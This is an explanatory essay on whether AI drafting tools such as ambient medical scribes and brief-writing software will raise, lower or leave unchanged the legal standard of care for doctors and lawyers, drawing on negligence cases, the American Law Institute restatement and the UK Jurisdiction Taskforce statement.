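# How AI drafting tools could shift standards of practice in professions

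## What a professional standard is and how a drafting tool could change it

A professional standard is the level of skill and care that people may expect from a member of a profession such as medicine, law or accountancy. Regulators and professional bodies write part of it down. Much of the rest comes from custom, meaning what members of the profession ordinarily do. Courts look to custom when they decide whether a doctor or a lawyer was negligent, so a change in working habits can, over some years, change what the law requires.

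One such change is that doctors, lawyers, auditors and consultants increasingly start from text produced by a drafting tool. A drafting tool is software that uses a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate more of it) to write the first version of a document, which a professional then edits and signs. An ambient scribe is a medical drafting tool that records a consultation and drafts a clinical note from the conversation.

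People disagree about how drafting with AI will affect professional standards. Some expect it to become part of competence, so that a professional who refuses to use it will eventually fall short. Others expect care to decline, because professionals will read finished drafts less carefully than they once wrote their own. Still others think the standard will stay roughly where it is because whoever signs a document remains responsible for it. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because "standard" has several meanings and because different legal tests lead to different conclusions about the same drafting habit.

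### From input to signature

*AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, describes the usual steps for an AI-drafted note. The AI scribe records the clinician's conversation with the patient and summarizes it, the clinician checks the summary for accuracy, and medical coders translate it into the codes on an insurance claim.

Suppose a patient sees a family doctor about tightness in the chest. The doctor decides whether to switch the scribe on and what to say aloud. A finding that the doctor notices but doesn't mention won't be in the recording. Speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Most of the selection happens in this last step, when the software drops the small talk, sorts the rest under headings and replaces the patient's words with clinical ones. For example, "it grips me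 a bit on the stairs, maybe twice since Easter" may become "intermittent exertional chest tightness", which omits both the count and the "maybe". A remark about a brother's heart attack may or may not be kept.

The doctor first sees the text at this point and can still change anything in it, whether by correcting a dose, deleting a symptom or rewriting the plan. Omissions are much harder to catch than a wrong dose, which is visible on the page, because the doctor has to remember the conversation or go back to the recording to find them. Some tools keep neither recordings nor transcripts, which GAO lists as an obstacle to independent assessment of their accuracy. It is just as much an obstacle for a doctor who wants to check a doubtful detail at the end of the day. Once the doctor signs the note, it is the doctor's own record, and coders work from it. Software that suggests codes is already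 widely used, and newer tools may assign them without a person, so the model's wording can affect what the insurer pays.

To draft a brief, the written argument filed with a court, a lawyer gives the tool the facts, the court and the result the client wants. Some tools then search a database of cases and feed the passages they find into the language model. A general chatbot without such a search may write the whole argument, including citations, from patterns it learned in training, which is one way nonexistent cases get into court papers. Either way, the draft already frames the issues and cites authorities. The lawyer decides which arguments to keep, whether each case exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and whether to sign. An argument may also be missing from the draft, like the heart attack in the earlier example.

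Verification, or checking a draft against its sources before signing, is in one respect easier for a legal brief than for a clinical note. Anyone can look up a case, and the opposing lawyer and the judge both have reason to, whereas the source of a clinical note is a conversation that only the clinician and patient heard. Invented citations are therefore likely to come to light far more often than missing symptoms, so the known failures of AI drafting probably over-represent lawyers.

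### Four things called a standard

Custom is the loosest kind of standard, and nobody enacts it. If most doctors in a clinic start from an AI scribe's draft, the clinic's custom has changed, even if nobody approved or noticed the change.

Written guidance changes only when a committee or a regulator changes it, and practice can differ from it for years. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) cites studies in which nearly half of physicians did not follow clinical practice guidelines. A written hospital policy that requires doctors to read every draft in full shows what the hospital wants, but it is weak evidence of what doctors do when they are busy.

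The standard of care is the level of skill and care that the law requires of a professional, below which conduct is negligent. A court applies it to one set of facts after harm has occurred, usually with the help of expert witnesses and often years later. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court ruled in July 2023 on what a cardiologist should have told a patient in April 2012. On that timetable, a court could rule in 2037 on a note that a doctor signed in 2026, and it would have to work out what was reasonable in 2026.

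A document's readers also have expectations of it. Insurers pay based on what a note records, clients want a memo soon and at a reasonable price, and judges expect every case in a brief to exist. These expectations matter even without a finding of negligence, because an insurer can refuse a claim and a client can leave. They can also change quickly. GAO warns that AI scribes could raise health spending if they capture more diagnoses and services than older methods did. Insurers used to fuller notes might start to treat a short one as inadequate, even when the care was the same. Judges have so far mostly restated an old expectation. In *The evolving standard*, Vandercruyssen and Drawbell quote a UK tax tribunal's statement in *Elden v HMRC* (2026) that the human who relies on the AI is responsible for accuracy.

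The same act can meet some of these standards and fail others. A doctor who signs drafts after a glance may follow the clinic's custom and satisfy the insurer but break the hospital's policy. Whether the doctor is also negligent depends on the legal test, and the tests differ mainly in how much weight custom carries.

### When courts follow custom and when they do not

In the classic American case about a trade that was slow to adopt new equipment, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928 when a gale rose off the New Jersey coast and two of the barges sank. The weather bureau at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day. Four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because their masters had heard the morning forecast. The evening forecast predicted worse weather, but the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*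 missed it because their radios, which belonged to the masters, did not work.

The tugs' owner could argue that only one towing company supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected that defence in his 1932 opinion, which Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* reproduces in full. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually common practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts ultimately decide what care requires.

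Two details limit how widely the case applies. Hand described the radio sets as cheap, reasonably reliable and the only means of learning about the danger. The analogy works only if a drafting tool also fits that description, and people dispute whether such tools are reliable. Hand also found that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so the decision did not depend on his remark about a whole calling. His reasoning can also count against the users of a new device. For some precautions, he wrote, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Under this rule, professionals who signed drafts unread could not defend themselves by showing that everyone else in their profession did the same.

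For most of the twentieth century, American courts treated doctors differently and let medical custom set the legal standard. Peters gives two usual justifications: that lay juries should not be able to condemn what practising physicians widely do, and that physicians, unlike railways or merchants, will put their patients' interests ahead of their own income. Under a decision that the Wisconsin Supreme Court affirmed in 2017, customary care did not need scientific testing to count as the standard. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Washington Supreme Court found an ophthalmologist negligent for not testing a 32-year-old for glaucoma. The specialty did not routinely screen anyone under 40, and the risk at that age was about one in 25,000. The case has few admirers, and Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025) notes that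 even the American Law Institute's reformers call it anomalous.

English law protects professionals differently. John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, and experts at the 1957 trial disagreed about his treatment. *A responsible body of medical men*, an account by the medical defence organisation MDDUS, reports that one psychiatrist called the lack of manual restraint "foolhardy", while others thought that the doctor had acted properly. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if they follow a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible ...", even if another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital. Under *Bolam*, a minority practice can be lawful, and so can two opposite practices, if a responsible body of doctors supports each one.

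Even a very small minority of practitioners can count as a responsible body of professional opinion. In *De Freitas v O'Brien*, a spinal surgeon had carried out a second, exploratory operation without clear signs of a compressed nerve. The patient argued that the surgeon's experts spoke for a tiny and unrepresentative group, which numbered about eleven specialists out of perhaps a thousand surgeons. According to Casemine's *De Freitas v. O'Brien*, a summary of the appeal, the court held that a responsible body depends on its reputation, respectability and expertise rather than on its size. The trial judge also found that the surgeon had falsified the operation notes, but the appeal court held that this did not settle whether the decision to operate was negligent. The law treats the quality of a record and the quality of the care as separate questions, although a bad record can cause bad care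 later.

In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added a check on experts by saying that a court may reject expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though it expected this to happen very seldom. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old boy, had repeated breathing crises in hospital. The senior registrar did not come, and he suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that the failure to attend was a breach of duty, but the registrar said that attending would have made no difference because she would not have put in a breathing tube. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have put one in, and three said the opposite. The trial judge sympathised with the argument that leaving the tube out was neither logical nor reasonable, but declined to overrule distinguished specialists, and the family lost at every stage. *The Bolam Test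 Lives On* (1998), a comment on the case, objects that weighing competing witnesses is a judge's ordinary job and that judges restrict themselves in this way only in medical cases.

When courts have rejected the experts' view, the danger was obvious and the precaution was easy. In *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor withheld penicillin from a patient with septic skin, knowing that the organisms present could lead to septicaemia. He lost even though several distinguished colleagues said they would have done the same. In the other well-known example, *Edward Wong Finance Co Ltd v Johnson Stokes and Master*, a 1984 Privy Council appeal from Hong Kong, solicitors paid over mortgage money in return for the other side's promise to deliver the documents later. A dishonest solicitor kept the money. Nearly every firm in Hong Kong completed mortgages this way, but the court still found negligence because the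 risk was obvious and the solicitors could have guarded against it. *The Bolam Test Lives On* suggests that judges, being lawyers themselves, feel more able to condemn a legal practice than a medical one. If so, courts would defer less to lawyers' habit of filing unchecked briefs than to doctors' habit of signing unchecked notes.

*Bolam* and *Bolitho* remain the law for diagnosis and treatment, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023. Advice about risks is an exception, because a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure a patient knows the material risks of a recommended treatment, whatever a body of colleagues would consider enough. A drafted reply explaining those risks to a patient would therefore face a stricter test than a drafted note of the same appointment. Both cases also apply outside medicine, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and technology,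 applies them to AI in a draft statement.

The legal standard of care for doctors in the United States is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved its first restatement on medical malpractice. Courts often cite the institute's restatements of the law. Section 5 defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances, which include the state of medical knowledge and the resources at hand. Customary practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. A jury can find that a common practice falls below what the profession itself considers competent, in which case a doctor cannot defend it by showing that many others do the same. Under Section 6, following an authoritative written guideline can support a doctor's defence,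 but a patient cannot use a departure from one to prove a breach. In England, by contrast, Vandercruyssen and Drawbell write that falling below professional guidance may point towards breach, while following it does not give complete protection.

A restatement binds no court until the court adopts it. Peters, who advised the drafters and strongly favours the new rule, estimates that nearly half the states had already abandoned the custom test in law and that many others ignore it in practice. He concedes that confusing language makes a precise count virtually impossible. Nebraska's highest court was still defining the standard by customary practice in 2018, and New Jersey's model jury charge still directs jurors to expert testimony on standard medical practice. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) warn physicians in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that many courts will continue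 to rely significantly on prevailing practice, at least for now. The standard for American lawyers also remains closer to the old rule. The institute's separate restatement on lawyers, from 2000, uses normal professional practice to define the ordinary standard of care, and the 2024 text does not change it.

### A hundred clinicians and one scribe

An invented example shows how much these tests differ. In one specialty, 100 clinicians have access to the same ambient scribe, and patients sue two of them. One used the scribe and read the draft carefully but missed an error that led to harm. The other wrote notes by hand and forgot an allergy that the patient had mentioned and a recording would have captured. The table shows what an expert witness could truthfully say about the choice of method as more clinicians use the scribe.

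| Users per 100 | Strict custom test | *Bolam* with *Bolitho* | Section 5 of the Restatement | *The T.J. Hooper* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The user departed from usual practice | Ten careful users can be a responsible body, and so can the other ninety | Peers may regard both methods as competent | Handwriting is careless only if the scribe is cheap, reliable and prevents serious harm |
| 50 | No usual practice exists | Each method has its responsible body | Peers probably regard both as competent | The question is the same, with more experience to answer it |
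| 90 | The handwriter departed from usual practice | Ten handwriters with sound reasons keep their protection | Handwriting fails only if peers have ceased to regard it as competent | Wide use is persuasive and never decisive |

When the scribe has ten users, only they risk being found negligent for their choice, and only under the custom test. Peters criticizes this effect on doctors who "lead the pack". An English court would ask whether the ten have standing and expertise and can give sensible reasons, and after *De Freitas* ten may well be enough. Section 5 leads to a similar result because peers can regard a method as competent without using it themselves. The practice is then *permitted*, meaning that using the tool is not negligent even though few people use it.

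Once fifty clinicians use the tool, no expert can identify a custom. Peters notes that witnesses in that situation rely on their own sense of good medicine. Somewhere past this point, using it becomes *ordinary*, in the sense that most peers do, but the law does not change when the fifty-first clinician signs up.

Once ninety clinicians in a hundred use the scribe, the claim against one who writes notes by hand starts to look serious, at least in a state that follows custom. Even there, the patient's expert should be asked in cross-examination why the ninety use it. GAO cites a study in which scribes cut documentation time by 20 percent, or two minutes an appointment. If clinicians adopted the tool to save those two minutes, its popularity is weak evidence of what a patient's safety requires. Under *Bolam*, the ten who hold out are safe as long as their reasons survive scrutiny. Those reasons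 might be that their patients talk less freely when recorded, or that the tool handles the local accent badly. Use becomes *required*, meaning that not using the tool is negligent, only when no responsible body defends the older method or when the defence of it no longer makes sense. That could happen at seventy users or at ninety-nine, or never, even if use becomes nearly universal. Under section 5, much depends on how the ninety themselves would judge a careful handwritten note, and many of them would probably consider it good work.

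The tests differ more sharply over a worse habit. Suppose that eighty of the ninety users sign their drafts after a glance. Under a strict custom test, the defence has a strong witness, who can testify that most doctors do this. Under section 5, the same witness has to say whether peers regard a glance as competent, and many doctors who glance would say no. An English judge would ask whether the eighty had weighed the risk against the benefit. Their expert might argue that reading every note in full takes time away from patients. That argument has merit, but it is weaker if the read takes a minute and the omitted item is an allergy. Under Hand's reasoning, their numbers would not help the eighty. The choice of legal test thus matters more for how carefully people check drafts than for whether they use the tool. It matters only as far as jurors follow their instructions, which researchers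 have tried to measure in experiments with mock jurors.

### Adoption in 2026

American medicine is currently between the first two rows of the table. GAO reports surveys by the American Medical Association in which the share of clinicians who use AI to help with documentation or medical coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. Because the figure combines two uses, the share who work from a scribe's draft can be no higher and is probably lower. The figure also doesn't show how many of a clinician's notes begin that way. At 3.5 points a year, the combined share would pass half in about 2032, though software rarely spreads at a constant rate. A national average also hides local custom. Scribes may already be ordinary in some hospital groups while small practices cannot afford them, and under section 5, courts should consider the resources available in the particular setting.

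The evidence for law is vaguer. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, of the law firm Hogan Lovells, write that AI is already part of professional work, including first drafts, but they do not say what share of lawyers use it. An expert telling a court what most solicitors do with an AI-drafted brief would be relying largely on impression. This problem is common in malpractice cases. Peters writes that experts often do not know, and could not hope to know, what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could establish it.

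## The view that competent practice will come to require AI drafting

Some senior lawyers expect that professionals will one day be negligent if they work without AI. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads the civil courts of England and Wales, was early to make this argument. In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) told professional negligence lawyers that not using AI could bring as much liability as using it badly. He said the idea had surprised people when he first raised it but still seemed obvious to him.

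### How a better tool becomes a duty

The argument begins with the standard of care, under which a court always compares the defendant with a reasonably competent member of the same profession. What such a person would do depends on what the public may fairly expect at the time. Berz (2026) distinguishes the fixed test from its changing content in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, though she rejects the conclusion that others draw from this. Email is a familiar example of such a change. In *Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (New England Biz Law Update, May 2026), the Boston attorney Christopher Hart points out that email became essential to legal practice over time, and that lawyers now need it for electronic filing and court notices.

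The next premise is that once a tool is reliable, affordable and common among competent peers, a professional who works without it needs a good reason, even if the tool is imperfect. Vos argued that professionals must adopt widely recognised practices, and that in every field these will come to include AI. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, warned a Sydney audience against "illogically holding AI to a different standard" from people, whose errors the legal system already tolerates. For an AI-drafted clinical note, the fair comparison is with the note a doctor would write from memory at the end of a long clinic.

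Finally, the argument requires a loss that the tool would have prevented. In the invented example of the hundred clinicians, the doctor who wrote notes by hand forgot to include a penicillin allergy that a recording would have captured. Suppose a colleague relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. If nearly every clinician uses a cheap and reliable AI scribe that would have caught the allergy, the patient's lawyer can present the doctor's failure to use one much as another lawyer would present a failure to order a blood test.

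The conclusion is hard to reject if all the premises are true. But the premises can be true of some tools but not others, and supporters of the argument have mostly had tools in mind that do something other than drafting.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The most authoritative version of the argument is in the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by Vos, published in July 2026. The statement concludes that existing English law can resolve most disputes about harm from AI, and that a professional can be liable for failing to use AI. According to the taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a six-person team that included Matthew Lavy KC drafted the statement in consultation with a wider group of experts.

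According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whether failing to use AI is a breach depends on whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism should have used AI" (quoted in Legal Futures, *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). A court would look at any rules or guidance from professional bodies and at expert evidence about what competent professionals in the field do. The taskforce also described reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific" (Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026). On that approach, a court might rule that a particular auditor should have used AI to test a particular set of payments, but it would not rule that accountants in general must use it.

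There is some tension between asking what a professional *should* have done and relying on evidence of what professionals *do*. If the experts only describe existing habits, a duty to use AI can arise only after most peers have adopted it. A court could impose the duty sooner by applying *Bolitho*, if working without the tool no longer had a logical defence. Clyde & Co read the taskforce's example of a radiologist this way.

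Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists that example and two others:

- A radiologist does not use a system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and was available at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for anomalies and fraud in a business with so many similar transactions that people could not practically review each one.
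- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents.

In all three examples, the software finds things that people would miss or would not have time to look for, whereas a drafting tool mostly produces text that the professional could have written more slowly. The solicitor's duty is also only to raise the option with a client, who may decline. Drafting does appear in an example from the consultation version that Vandercruyssen and Drawbell describe, but there a barrister is at fault for using AI carelessly, by failing to review incorrect submissions that it wrote.

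The statement does not bind any court. English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that this one will be persuasive too. A judge can adopt the taskforce's answer on whether a cryptoasset is property because that is a question of law, but whether a competent family doctor needs an AI scribe depends on evidence. A judge could therefore accept the whole statement and still find in favour of a doctor who writes notes by hand.

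Practising lawyers are cautious about how far the duty extends today. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell think failing to use AI will not often be negligent for now, since confidentiality, cost, unreliability or a client's instructions may justify not using it. They add that professionals should think these reasons through at the time, because a general objection to AI made after a claim will be less convincing. Cripps, in *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI*, likewise considers a professional unlikely to be negligent simply because AI existed and they did not use it.

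### American lawyers and the duty to keep up with technology

In the United States, supporters of this view can point to Comment 8 to Rule 1.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, under which lawyers should keep abreast of changes in practice, including "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". In *Is saying no to AI saying yes to legal malpractice*, Barone cites a survey, last updated in March 2023, which found that 40 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the comment or an equivalent. Florida also requires three hours of continuing education in technology. In 2025 the State Bar of Michigan said that the duty of competence covers generative AI. Barone argues that lawyers who fail to engage with these tools may be breaching their ethical obligations.

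A lawyer could comply with Comment 8 without using AI, for example by studying drafting tools carefully and deciding that checking their output would take longer than writing from scratch. New Hampshire's version is narrower. It covers only the "readily determinable" benefits and risks of technology "used by the lawyer", so, read literally, it requires a lawyer who uses no AI to learn little about it. The main effect of these rules is probably that lawyers cannot claim to have good reasons for rejecting a drafting tool they have never looked at.

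So far, lawyers seem to face claims only for using AI badly. When New England Biz Law Update interviewed Hart in May 2026, he knew of no malpractice claim for failing to use it. Eileen Garczynski, who surveys legal malpractice claims every year, saw a "huge uptick" in claims related to AI but none against a lawyer for not using it. No such claim seems to have made the news since, although that is weak evidence because many claims settle privately.

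Hart still expects claims against lawyers for not using AI. Brian Lamoureux, who sits on a Rhode Island Supreme Court committee on AI, thinks they may take a while. He finds the comparison with email misleading because he sees email and online research as low-risk tools and adopting AI as high-risk. Stories about lawyers who got into trouble for misusing AI have also made others reluctant to adopt it. Their reluctance slows AI use from becoming customary, and a claim for not using it would depend on that custom.

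### Predictions for medicine

David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, expects the standard of care in medicine to follow physicians' adoption of AI. In Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), he calls it "very likely" that AI will reshape the standard, but gradually, in certain subspecialties and "in fits and starts". He explained on a Medical Economics podcast that, under the custom test, physicians cannot breach the standard by not using a tool while too few others in their subspecialty use it. If he is right, radiologists could have a duty to use AI years before family doctors do, and a duty to use one kind of AI would not imply a duty to use another.

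Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also thinks AI could eventually redefine the standard of care. Her team questioned seven American surgeons and 11 from the EU in online focus groups. The surgeons did not yet regard AI as part of the standard of care, but most expected it to become so. The group was small, and what surgeons expect of AI in general may not apply to clinical notes.

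For now, Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), doctors are safest if they use AI to confirm their own judgment, not to replace it. Drafting does not fit this advice well, because an AI scribe writes the note first and the doctor confirms it. The doctor could instead write the note and have the same software list anything in the recording that the note left out. If the benefit to patients comes from catching a forgotten allergy, this check could provide it without an AI draft. Competent practice might therefore come to require AI for checking documents but not for writing them.

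### Why results in diagnosis don't settle the question for drafting

The strongest results for medical AI are in diagnosis. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. If such a system did anywhere near as well with real patients, a doctor would struggle to justify ignoring it.

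*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This trial is more useful to a negligence court than Microsoft's simulation because it compares two ways professionals could actually work. The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection, because the 12 percent reduction in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant.

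Berz argues that even a proven statistical advantage does not create a duty by itself. In her view, a doctor has a duty to use an AI system only if an institution has endorsed it and the doctor knows enough about it to make an informed judgment about the patient. Otherwise, better average results could hide systematic harm to a minority group. One could object that doctors rightly prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even when nobody fully understands how. This objection is stronger against her requirement that doctors understand the system than against her requirement of endorsement, since regulators approve drugs before doctors prescribe them.

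*The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did*, in The American Bazaar, makes the simpler objection that the law has never required physicians to use every available tool. That is true, but supporters of a duty to use AI need only claim that physicians must use the tools a competent peer would use.

Notes and briefs need evidence of their own. For notes, researchers would have to compare the versions that doctors sign, because the doctor's corrections are part of the method. They would need to record every consultation, including those with handwritten notes, and count only the errors that could change a patient's care. If such errors are rare, the study would have to be large. Suppose that one handwritten note in 1,000 contained such an error and that the scribe halved this rate. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 47,000 notes in each group to have an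 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A study of that size would be nearly as large as the Swedish trial. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but some doctors make more of them than others.

For briefs, researchers could give the same case file to lawyers with and without the tool and ask judges to assess the results without knowing who had used it. The study should mainly measure whether the signed briefs make better arguments or contain fewer errors. Saving time matters for the fee, but it does not show that a lawyer who wrote more slowly caused the client to lose.

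### Proving that the tool would have helped

A claimant who proves that a professional should have used AI must also prove that the failure to use it caused their loss. Clyde & Co explain that in England this means showing what would probably have happened with reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody can recreate what the AI would have produced. Lamoureux sees the same problem in the United States, where a lawyer's client would have to prove that using a particular tool at a particular time with a particular prompt would have changed the outcome.

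The mammography trial shows how difficult this can be even with good data. Two radiologists without AI missed 26.2 percent of cancers, while radiologists with AI missed 19.5 percent. If AI-supported reading found every cancer that ordinary reading finds, there would be about a one-in-four chance that it would have found a cancer that ordinary reading missed, well short of "more likely than not". The chance would be higher if the two methods miss different cancers, but the overall detection rates don't show whether they do.

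An expert could also run the software on this patient's mammogram, which the hospital probably still has. That isn't possible for the patient with the forgotten allergy if nobody recorded the consultation. A legal brief falls between these two cases. Anyone can put the surviving case file through a drafting tool, but the output varies with the prompt and even between runs, and the version on sale by the time of trial may be much better than the one the lawyer could have used.

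The taskforce does not regard these difficulties as worse than those in other fields. Its final statement also mentions the rule on "material contribution to damage", which Mishcon de Reya describes as a limited exception for cases where several breaches of duty together cause one harm. That rule does little to help a claimant whose only complaint is that the professional did not use AI. Berz suggests that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control. That could help a patient whose hospital deleted a scribe's recording, but not one whose doctor never made a recording.

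### Cost and unequal access

Not every professional can afford the same tools. In Medical Economics' *Defining AI liability* (2025), Simon asks what happens when local resources limit adoption. Small practices could face an unfair standard if courts treated whatever a large hospital group can buy as normal. The taskforce partly addresses this by comparing professionals with peers of similar rank and specialism, and by limiting the radiologist example to a reasonably priced system. Falling prices would also help, and Vos expects AI tools to become increasingly available to every professional.

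Lawyers, however, may not be allowed to use the cheapest tool. The taskforce considers it "highly likely to be a breach of duty" for a solicitor to put confidential or privileged information into an AI system that is not suitably secure. A solicitor who works alone may therefore have access to a free chatbot but be unable to use it for client work. They may have to buy a secure product, and would also need time to test it and check its output. Barone suggests running a model on the firm's own computers, which protects confidentiality but requires someone to maintain it.

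Because of these differences, large organisations will probably require AI drafting before any court does. Hospitals can tell their staff to use a scribe, and law firms can build a drafting tool into their procedures. The American Medical Association is already concerned about employers requiring AI. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports the association's position that hospitals, insurers and others should be responsible when the required use of a specific AI product causes harmful errors.

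### What clients may reasonably be charged

Rules against unreasonable fees may push lawyers to use AI sooner than negligence law does. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes ten hours to write a brief by hand, for a fee of $3,000. With a drafting tool, the lawyer spends one hour giving instructions and four hours checking and rewriting, so the fee falls to $1,500. The State Bar of Michigan's 2025 report, which Barone quotes, says that failing to use AI that "materially reduces the cost" of legal services could arguably lead to an unreasonable fee.

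This argument avoids most of the difficulty of proving causation. The client does not have to show that an AI-assisted brief would have won the case, because the loss is the extra $1,500. The client would still need evidence that the cheaper brief would have been as good, and probably that comparable lawyers charge less. The argument has no close equivalent for doctors in the United States, because insurers there generally pay for the visit rather than for the time spent writing the note.

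Clients may force the change without going to court. Vos cannot see them paying for "armies of para-legals" to check documents for a stock market flotation when a machine can do it for nothing. The Law Society Gazette also says clients are unlikely to pay for work that properly supervised technology can complete more efficiently. Vos makes an exception for areas where people especially want a human lawyer, such as advice to parents in care proceedings. Elsewhere, price alone could make AI drafting common, even if nobody has shown that it improves the work.

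Fixed fees are harder to judge. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the rule on reasonable fees to work done with AI. Thomson Reuters objects that the opinion may allow clients to dispute a fixed fee just because the lawyer finished quickly. It would rather presume that lawyers who have AI will use it, and adds that some people would call this an obligation. The company sells AI tools to lawyers, so it has a commercial interest in that presumption, but its objection is reasonable. A lawyer who agrees to a fixed fee takes the risk that the work will run long, and has less reason to take that risk if the client can reclaim part of the fee when the work goes quickly.

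The fee also affects how carefully a lawyer can check a draft. If competition pushed the price of the brief down to $900, the lawyer in the example would be paid for only three of the five hours the work takes. Most of those five hours go into checking and rewriting, and a client would struggle to tell if the lawyer had skipped some of the checks.

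## The view that routine reliance will lower the standard of care

A lawyer whose fee no longer covers careful checking may skip some of it. One lawyer's shortcut does not change what the law expects of the others, so anyone who thinks that AI drafting will lower the standard of care has to explain how shortcuts turn into a norm. The usual explanation is drift, a gradual lowering of what a profession accepts, without anyone deciding on it. The argument has five steps:

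1. **The draft anchors the text.** Anchoring is the tendency of the final document to stay close to the draft. Professionals must leave in errors and gaps that they would not have produced themselves.
2. **Checking gets lighter.** Because most drafts are fine, professionals must start to read them less carefully, and by more than any improvement in the tool justifies.
3. **Lightly checked documents become common.** Much of the profession must use such tools, and the shortcuts must leave similar faults behind.
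4. **People come to see these documents as normal.** Peers, supervisors and expert witnesses must change their opinion of what good work is, as well as their habits.
5. **The law follows.** The legal test must measure conduct against what the profession now does or accepts.

The steps of the argument before the one about courts are empirical claims, which researchers can test by watching professionals work and asking them what they think of the results. The final step is a legal claim, and whether it is true depends on the jurisdiction. It is also easy to overestimate how likely an argument with many steps is to be right. Someone who thinks each step is 80 percent likely, given the steps before it, should put the chance that the whole argument is right at about one in three.

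### A finding that disappears from the notes

Suppose 100 family doctors each see 200 patients a year with low back pain. They ask every patient about bladder control, because losing it can mean that a disc is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, which needs urgent surgery. Almost everyone says nothing has changed. Recording that answer is useful mainly later. If a patient arrives at a hospital two days afterwards unable to pass urine, the note shows that the problem is new.

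The doctors then adopt an ambient scribe that tends to shorten notes by dropping normal findings. All the figures are invented.

| Period | Drafts without the answer | Gaps that doctors fill | Signed notes without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten notes | No drafts | None | 20% |
| First year with the scribe | 40% | 3 in 4 | 10% |
| Third year | 40% | 1 in 4 | 30% |
| Fifth year, with a shorter default template | 80% | 1 in 4 | 60% |

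In the first year the scribe improves the notes, because the doctors read each draft closely and fill most of the gaps. They still show some anchoring, leaving a quarter of the gaps unfilled even though they asked the question. By the third year each doctor has signed hundreds of these notes without trouble and checks less, and the notes are now worse than the handwritten ones. The omission is still a minority habit, and since it affects 40 percent of drafts, it would remain one even if everyone stopped checking. It becomes the majority practice only when the vendor changes the template. Doctors who join the group in the fifth year learn from notes that mostly lack the answer, and a supervisor who samples the files sees nothing unusual.

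A patient now sues because a hospital doctor could not tell from the family doctor's note whether the bladder trouble was new, and so delayed a scan. Under a strict custom test, the defence expert can truthfully say that most notes omit the answer, and the profession's opinion of those notes does not matter. Under *Bolam*, the 30 percent of the third year might have been enough, if responsible doctors were prepared to defend the practice. Section 5 of the American restatement depends on what peers regard as competent, so the standard falls only if the doctors have also changed their minds. If most of the hundred doctors would still say that the answer belongs in the note, the legal standard stays the same despite the change in their habits.

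### How a known fault becomes acceptable

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of such a change in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 study of the space shuttle that broke apart after lift-off in January 1986. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers breaking the rules, but the records showed people following a clear procedure, in which each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. She called this the *normalization of deviance*.

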